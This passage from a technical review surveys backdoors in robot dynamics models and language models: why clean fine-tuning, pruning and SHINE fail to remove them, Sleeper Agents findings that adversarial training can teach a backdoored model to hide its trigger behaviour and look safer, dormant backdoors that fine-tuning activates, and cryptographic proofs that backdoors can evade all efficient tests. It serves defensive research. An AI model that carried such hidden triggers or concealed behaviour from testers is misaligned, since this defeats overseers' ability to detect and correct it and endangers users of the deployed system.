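Riaño and colleagues stress that after every fine-tuning repair, more than a quarter of the planner's triggered steps remained aligned with the target. The lowest of these figures are weaker evidence that the repairs failed than they seem, because Reacher's actions have only two dimensions and a random direction has a cosine above 0.8 with any given target about 20% of the time. The 27% after attention distillation might therefore include many steps that match the target by chance. The low success rate is better evidence that this repair failed.

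### Why clean training leaves the response in place

For a squared prediction error, the gradient that fine-tuning follows is

∇L = (2/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ (f(zᵢ, aᵢ) − z′ᵢ)

where Jᵢ measures how the prediction for step i changes with the weights. Each step contributes in proportion to its own error. If none of the N recorded steps meets the trigger condition, the false predictions contribute nothing. The other steps contribute little as well, because a well-made backdoored model already predicts them accurately.

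Including a few triggered steps by chance would hardly help, because averaging dilutes their contribution here just as it does in clean validation.

Fine-tuning can still disturb the planted response, because the same weights serve both triggered and ordinary inputs, but nothing in the data corrects the disturbed prediction. If a repaired arm makes the attacker's shove on 40% of steps and moves in unrelated directions on the rest, its average cosine is 0.4, close to the 0.399 that Riaño and colleagues measured after clean fine-tuning. The unrelated moves are not necessarily useful, and the arm also has to recover from the shoves.

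Fine-tuning may also fail to repair the encoder. In the kitchen, clean recordings never include the sticker, so fine-tuning on them doesn't directly train the encoder to change the latent state that the sticker produces. Even a perfectly repaired transition function would then start its rollouts from the wrong state, and the planner might choose a push that suits a mug in a different position.

An experiment on the attack supports this explanation. Riaño and colleagues left out the part that makes the planner prefer the target action but kept the part that redirects the encoder. No triggered steps were aligned with the target action, yet the planner succeeded in only 4% of triggered episodes, compared with 76% of clean ones. A repair that removes only the preference for one action could therefore leave the planner failing about as often in triggered episodes.

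### Stronger fine-tuning

Riaño and colleagues also fine-tuned the Walker model with larger weight updates (a higher learning rate) and with less clean data. They fine-tuned an unpoisoned model in the same way. The table shows returns without the patch, then with it.

| Clean data | Learning rate | Backdoored model | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
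| Full | 0.003 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |
| Limited | 0.0001 | 964 → 49 | 957 → 954 |
| Limited | 0.001 | 959 → 120 | 890 → 865 |
| Limited | 0.003 | 52 → 59 | 51 → 43 |

The strongest fine-tuning on the full data closed the gap between clean and triggered returns, but left both at 648, about two-thirds of the original clean return. Even that result may not be reliable. The same procedure nearly destroyed the unpoisoned model, so the poisoned model's return could owe a lot to luck in one training run. Fine-tuning on limited data made both models useless.

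A user also could not tell which setting worked, because measuring triggered returns requires the trigger. A user who chose the setting with the highest clean return would pick the model that scores 964, which still drops to 49 when the patch appears.

### Pruning and SHINE against a lasting backdoor

Huang and colleagues tested fine-pruning on their DreamerV3 backdoor in the finger task. The magenta sphere halved the return in the unrepaired model. Pruning 5% of units reduced this drop in return to 31%, and pruning 15% reduced it to 28%.

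Pruning 15% was no better in practice than pruning 5%, because it also lowered the clean return from 654 to 614. The return with the sphere works out to about 444 after 5% pruning and 440 after 15%, compared with 325 before pruning. These are averages over ten episodes of one task, so small differences mean little.

Pruning mainly shortened the attack. With 15% pruning, the distance between the robot's action and the target after the sphere disappeared rose from 0.008 to 0.53, more than halfway to the unpoisoned model's 0.93. While the sphere was visible, the distance stayed below 0.03, so the attacker kept almost complete control. A version of the backdoor that Huang and colleagues had not trained to persist reduced the return by 21%, which suggests that most of the 28% loss remaining after pruning comes from the period when the sphere is visible.

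SHINE, which retrains a policy to rely less on suspected trigger features, did worse than pruning. It lowered the clean return without weakening the attack, so the return with the sphere fell to about 200. Huang and colleagues don't explain the failure, but it may have happened because SHINE had only clean interaction to work from, where the features that most influence the robot's decisions are the ones it needs for the task. Reducing their influence would damage normal behaviour and leave the response to the sphere unchanged.

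### What language models add

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive retraining comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues introduced Anthropic's deliberately backdoored language models. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour became harder to provoke in tests and the model looked safer than it was.

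Removing a backdoor is a clearer task when the defender knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes this, so the defender can produce any number of triggered prompts and change the model until it responds to them as if the trigger were absent. Two other 2026 studies examine whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues studied eight backdoors in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. As a control, they trained on clean text for 20 steps, about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors remained active. Training a model for the same number of steps to ignore one trigger sometimes disabled other backdoors too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed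 one that switched it to French, but removing one that produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact.

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also disabled another when both removals required similar changes to the model's activations. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. The researchers concede that all eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have just learned to ignore odd groups of three words.

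A defender can exploit this transfer by planting a second backdoor and then removing it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this on language-model agents that use software tools in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They report that planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments, but their counts for the other outcomes total 44, which would put the figure nearer 62%. In 19 of those 44, the attacker's trigger still had an effect, but it set off the defender's planted action.

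Removing the defender's backdoor then disabled most of the attacker's backdoors that remained. Afterwards, the attacker's trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Attackers can make this harder by planting several backdoors. With two to four in the same model, adding the defender's backdoor erased only 36% of them, although removing it cleared most of the rest. Even when the repaired model behaved normally, its intermediate layers still contained traces of the original trigger.

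These results are more encouraging than those from repairing dynamics models, but the experiments may favour the defender. Huang, Puri and colleagues built the attacker's and the defender's backdoors to the same pattern, in which the agent outputs a phrase showing that it has recognised the trigger and then acts. A real attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the defender's.

No one seems to have tried this approach on a dynamics model. In the kitchen, the user could plant a response to a green sticker and then train the model to predict correctly when the green sticker is present. This training might also weaken a response to a red sticker. It seems less likely to affect a response to an upside-down mug in the far corner, because that is an ordinary scene with nothing added for the model to ignore.

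### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Fine-tuning on clean data can also make a model more dangerous. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a backdoor in an image classifier that does almost nothing until the user fine-tunes the model. The trigger worked on less than 1% of test images before fine-tuning and on more than 99% afterwards. The user's data was clean, and the attacker didn't need to know the user's task or dataset.

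The result held for five datasets. When Li, Wang and colleagues varied the fine-tuning method and its settings on one dataset, the trigger still worked at least 94% of the time. The model also passed seven detection methods, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, which test for a response that was not yet active.

For comparison, they fine-tuned classifiers with ordinary backdoors. The success rate of a BadNets trigger fell to 4.5% in one test but stayed at 98.6% in another. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a simple backdoor, but a user who doesn't have the trigger can't tell whether it has. For robot policies, Riaño and colleagues cite INFUSE, a 2026 attack designed to survive extensive fine-tuning.

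It is unknown whether a dynamics model can carry a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. If it can, a developer who checks a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it for their own robot would have to check it again. If the developer later ran a scene containing the trigger through both versions, only the fine-tuned one would fail, so they might blame the clean recordings they used for fine-tuning instead of the supplier.

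## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

When a detector fails, a better one might still succeed. A few mathematical results are stronger, proving that no test of a certain kind can find certain backdoors, or that a defence works against every attacker of a certain kind. Most concern classifiers or functions with a single output, so applying them to a dynamics model requires some inference.

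### Models that agree outside the trigger condition

Suppose an honest model and a backdoored one give exactly the same output on every input outside the trigger condition B. A tester runs one of them without knowing which. If every input the tester tries lies outside B, the test has the same result for both models.

The proof goes through the test one query at a time. The first query is the same for both models because the tester has seen nothing yet. Both models return the same output, so the tester chooses the same second query, and so on until the test ends. If the test uses random numbers, the argument holds for each possible set of them. It also applies to a robot in operation, since the same first image leads to the same plan, the same action and the same second image.

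If a random test enters B with probability q, its results for the honest and backdoored models differ with probability at most q. For example, a test that has a 1% chance of entering B and flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 6% of backdoored ones.

The argument requires the backdoored model to match the clean one exactly outside B, and the published backdoors only approximate this. Riaño and colleagues, for example, found slightly higher prediction errors on clean data. The argument also assumes that the tester sees only the model's outputs. Inspecting the weights or training data might reveal more, because two networks with identical outputs can have different weights, and poisoned training data may contain the trigger. A tester who can choose any input could enter B deliberately if they knew where it was, and a planner's simulated steps could enter it by accident.

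Nothing in this argument shows that a thorough search for B must fail. The proofs that it can fail use cryptography.

### Tests with limited computing time

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that shows how to get any application approved by changing a few of its digits. The bank can test the model as much as it likes before using it.

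They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr(A flags an honest model) − Pr(A flags a backdoored model)| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, a security parameter similar to the length of a key. A difference is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over any other fixed power of n.

The definition has two main versions. A black-box tester can only choose inputs and observe outputs, while a white-box tester also has every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, because a white-box tester can also run every black-box test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also define a weaker version for testers who see only averages, such as the expected loss. Validation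 on clean data that reports only mean errors is a test of this kind.

The black-box result applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves differently from the original only when its input contains a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature, so an efficient way to do it would break the signature scheme.

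A tester who reads the weights may notice the part that checks signatures and reject the model, but still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor. Examples of triggered inputs don't help the tester find new ones, because the tester can't use old signatures to make new ones. If someone used such a backdoor against a robot, a saved image of the trigger would let the user reproduce that failure but not predict the next trigger.

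*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tested the signature method on image classifiers. The attack worked, but processing the signatures required significant extra computation.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that any network can be rewritten so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes it. Fine-tuning on clean data would then leave the backdoor intact. But the user would probably become suspicious, because the model would not learn anything from fine-tuning.

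### The white-box result and its extensions

The white-box result of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues covers far fewer models. Each has one hidden layer of random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Distinguishing them from ordinary random weights would be at least as hard as certain lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently. A second version, for networks with a different activation function, relies on the assumed difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

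In both versions, the attacker uses the data and training algorithm the user requested and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the supplier ran the right algorithm on the right data would therefore not rule out a backdoor. The user would also have to supply the random numbers or verify how the supplier generated them.

The theorem doesn't cover models like DreamerV3 or LeWorldModel, because their training changes the hidden layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof avoids the complications of several layers, and that the known distribution of random weights provides a clear standard for what counts as a clean model. The weights of a fully trained network have no known distribution.

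According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the guarantee to arbitrary neural networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique, which remains impractical, rewrites programs so that no efficient test can distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee for deep networks, under which even unlimited computing power would hardly help a white-box tester.

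*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims a formal guarantee for modern convolutional networks and transformers. In one test on an image classifier, the trigger caused the backdoored model to label ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean model. The backdoored model's overall accuracy was 91%, and the clean model's was 94%. If clean models reliably score 94%, a user could detect that difference by training a few for comparison, so the formal guarantee can't rule out detection by this method.

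### The defendability game

A monitor on a working robot has an advantage over these testers, because it can examine the input that may contain the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied how much this helps. They defined a game for functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a known class F.
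2. A random draw from D decides the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different output from f at x*, but differ from f with probability at most ε on inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description, but doesn't have the other function for comparison. Guessing wins half the time.

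Suppose the inputs are 100 equally likely positions of a mug on a table. Each function in F outputs 1 at exactly one position, perhaps the only one where the mug would tip over. The attacker chooses the f that outputs 1 at position 17, and the random trigger is position 60. Since f outputs 0 at position 60, f* must output 1 there and therefore 0 at position 17. The two functions differ at two positions, so ε must be at least 0.02.

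The defender can answer "backdoored" whenever the function outputs 1 at the given position. An honest function does this at one random position in 100, so the defender is right 99% of the time. With a backdoored function, the defender is wrong only if the trigger is position 17, which also has a 1% chance, so the defender wins 99% of games overall.

The random trigger is essential here. If the attacker could choose f after seeing that the trigger was position 60, f could output 1 there, and the backdoored function f* could output 1 at some other random position instead. The backdoored function would then output 0 at the trigger, as an honest function does almost everywhere, and the defender could do little better than guess.

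The defender also loses this advantage if F contains every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 100 positions. The attacker can choose f by tossing a coin for each position, then change only the value at the trigger. The changed function is exactly as random as the original, so the defender wins half the time.

### VC dimension and limited computation

The difference between these two classes is their VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a class can assign every combination of 0s and 1s. It is 1 for the first class and 100 for the second. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

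max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, uses the results to predict its output at the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual output, the defender reports a backdoor. This works because changes to the function are too rare to affect most of the samples.

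With ε = 0.00001, the proof uses samples of about 20,000 inputs, and each sample has at most a 20% chance of including a changed input. Given enough repetitions, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games if the VC dimension is 100, but the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing if it is a million. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with the number of weights, so it could easily be too high for the bound to be useful in a large model.

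For a fixed class, a rarer trigger makes this defender's task easier, although it makes clean validation less likely to find the backdoor. The attacker can change less of the function, so the rest is better evidence of what the output should be.

The general voting method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes a very wide range of practical programs. In this proof, the original function looks random to anyone without its key. The attacker changes one output among 2ⁿ, and obfuscation hides which one. An efficient defender could do little better than guess, although a defender with unlimited time would almost always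 win because ε is so small.

Defence can also be easier than learning. For a small decision tree with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only has to count how many tests an input goes through before the tree gives an answer. A change that affects very few inputs must involve a long path through the tree, which ordinary inputs rarely follow.

A similar check fails for some logical formulas. Thomas Read found two formulas whose outputs differ on only one input, yet every component of the backdoored formula receives each combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so looking for components with unusual inputs would not reveal the trigger. By analogy, monitoring each neuron separately could miss a backdoor in a neural network even if the tester saw the trigger.

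The game requires a random trigger, so the positive results don't protect a user against a supplier who chooses a yellow rider as the trigger and designs the whole model around it. The negative result should still apply, since being free to choose the trigger can only help the attacker. Both statements are inferences from the rules of the game.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain how a user could remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their method applies when the true relationship between inputs and outputs has a known mathematical form.

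Suppose the true relationship is the line y = 2x + 1, and a model predicts it correctly almost everywhere but outputs 0 at x = 10. A user who needs a prediction for x = 10 can query the model at two random points instead. If it outputs 5 at x = 2 and 13 at x = 6, the line through those points gives 21 at x = 10, which is correct. The user repeats this with other random points and takes the median, so a few wrong outputs have little effect.

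With many input dimensions, the user has to choose each pair of points on a line through the input of interest, but each point on its own still looks like a typical input. An attacker can corrupt the model around a chosen input, but can't corrupt it on a large share of typical inputs without lowering its average accuracy. The defence relies on that average accuracy, which clean validation can measure directly.

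This approach differs from randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over inputs near the original. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that smoothing works if the user knows a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. But an attacker who knows the amount of smoothing can prepare a larger change.

The basic version for linear functions needs no new data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, n. But it can considerably amplify small errors in the model. To guarantee a final error of at most δ, the theorem requires the original model's error to be at most δ/(20n) on almost all inputs. For 256 dimensions and a final error of 0.1, that limit is about 0.00002. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a version in which errors grow more slowly, but it requires the noise in the true outputs to be harmless. They give other versions for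 polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

The basic theorem also assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a known region, which a robot's states are not. Contact also makes the robot's dynamics far from linear. For example, a slightly harder push can tip a mug over instead of sliding it. Physical laws might make a similar correction possible for simple motion, such as that of a free-moving arm, but nobody seems to have proved this.

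A compromised encoder creates a further difficulty, though this is also an inference. In this theorem, the attacker controls only the model, not the true outputs. In a latent dynamics model, the supplier's encoder produces the "true" next latent state, so the attacker has partial control over the true outputs as well. The user would have to apply the correction to independently measured quantities, such as joint angles.

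### Guarantees for policies

In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved a guarantee for a user who lacks the resources to retrain a backdoored policy. The user first runs the policy without the trigger to estimate a "safe subspace", the directions in which states normally vary. In later use, the defence projects each observed state onto this subspace before the policy receives it.

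For example, if normal states vary only in their first coordinate and a trigger adds 5 to the second, projection turns (3, 5) back into (3, 0). The proof relies on an assumption about the trigger's subspace. The number of clean interactions needed to bring performance within ε of optimal is

O(D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²))

Here D is the dimension of the state, ε is the permitted loss of performance, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this bound by a factor of 10,000. Bharti and colleagues nevertheless report that the defence performed well on two Atari games.

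The same projection could remove a sticker trigger from a dynamics model's input if the sticker changed the image in an unusual direction. It would do little against a trigger such as an upside-down mug in the far corner if ordinary images already vary in the directions needed to represent that scene. The theorem concerns a policy's reward, so it gives no bound on the error of a dynamics model's predictions.

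*COPA*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, addresses a different threat, in which an attacker alters some of the recorded trajectories used to train a policy. It studies how to certify the resulting policy's robustness, which is more relevant to a developer who controls training than to a user who has downloaded a finished model.

### Backdoors planted through training data

The cryptographic proofs rely on powers that an attacker who can only alter training data doesn't have. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't create a trigger condition that is both easy to plant and practically impossible to reconstruct.

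The proof treats training as a way of learning the trigger condition. If a model can learn that condition from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn it too. An attacker can't use poisoned labels to plant a backdoor whose trigger condition no efficient method can learn. Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

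The defender needs examples labelled as triggered or untriggered, which is a serious limitation when the trigger is rare. The theorem concerns reconstruction and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. With enough labelled clips, a developer of driving software could probably train a network to recognise the yellow riders that activate Shuai and colleagues' backdoor, but the developer would first have to discover that yellow riders matter. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover this case directly, because the video model outputs images instead of one recognisable response.

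Kaneko's theorem does not cover a supplier who controls the weights, the random numbers or the way training uses the trigger. This excludes the malicious checkpoint supplier, although the published attacks on dynamics models have not been proved undetectable. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction. They find it more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in the informal sense that it is very hard to understand.

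### Continuous predictions and controllers

A model with continuous outputs can still have a black-box undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues cover models that output a number between −1 and 1, and the same argument should work for a model that outputs a latent state, since a valid signature can trigger changes to many numbers as easily as to one. Controlling the input precisely enough is likely to be harder. An attacker who places a sticker in front of a camera doesn't control each pixel exactly, and a small error could make the signature invalid. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that a modified version of the backdoor could tolerate some noise, but they don't test it with a camera.

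Christiano and colleagues suggest a version of the defendability game for continuous outputs but don't extend their theorems to it. The definition requires the mean squared difference between the original and backdoored functions to be at most ε, and their outputs at the trigger to differ by at least 1. A backdoor that adds an error of 0.1 to each of 16 predicted steps would not meet this definition at any single step, but could shift the end of a rollout by 1.6.

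The game also assumes that the defender can draw independent inputs from a fixed distribution. Consecutive camera images are not independent, and a controller changes the distribution because its actions affect which states the robot visits next. If the backdoored model leads the controller to choose different actions, the two functions no longer receive the same inputs. For a recurrent model, the input would have to be the whole history, which makes it even harder to collect enough independent examples.

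The cryptographic results still hold when a tester adds a controller. By definition, no efficient test can expose a white-box undetectable backdoor, whether the test trains an actor on the model and runs it on clean episodes, fine-tunes the model on clean data, or uses an efficient planner. The same is true of a black-box undetectable backdoor if the test uses only the model's outputs. But none of these proofs shows that a backdoor that controls the model's output also controls the robot.

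Undetectability before use also doesn't stop an independent sensor from revealing a false prediction once the trigger appears.
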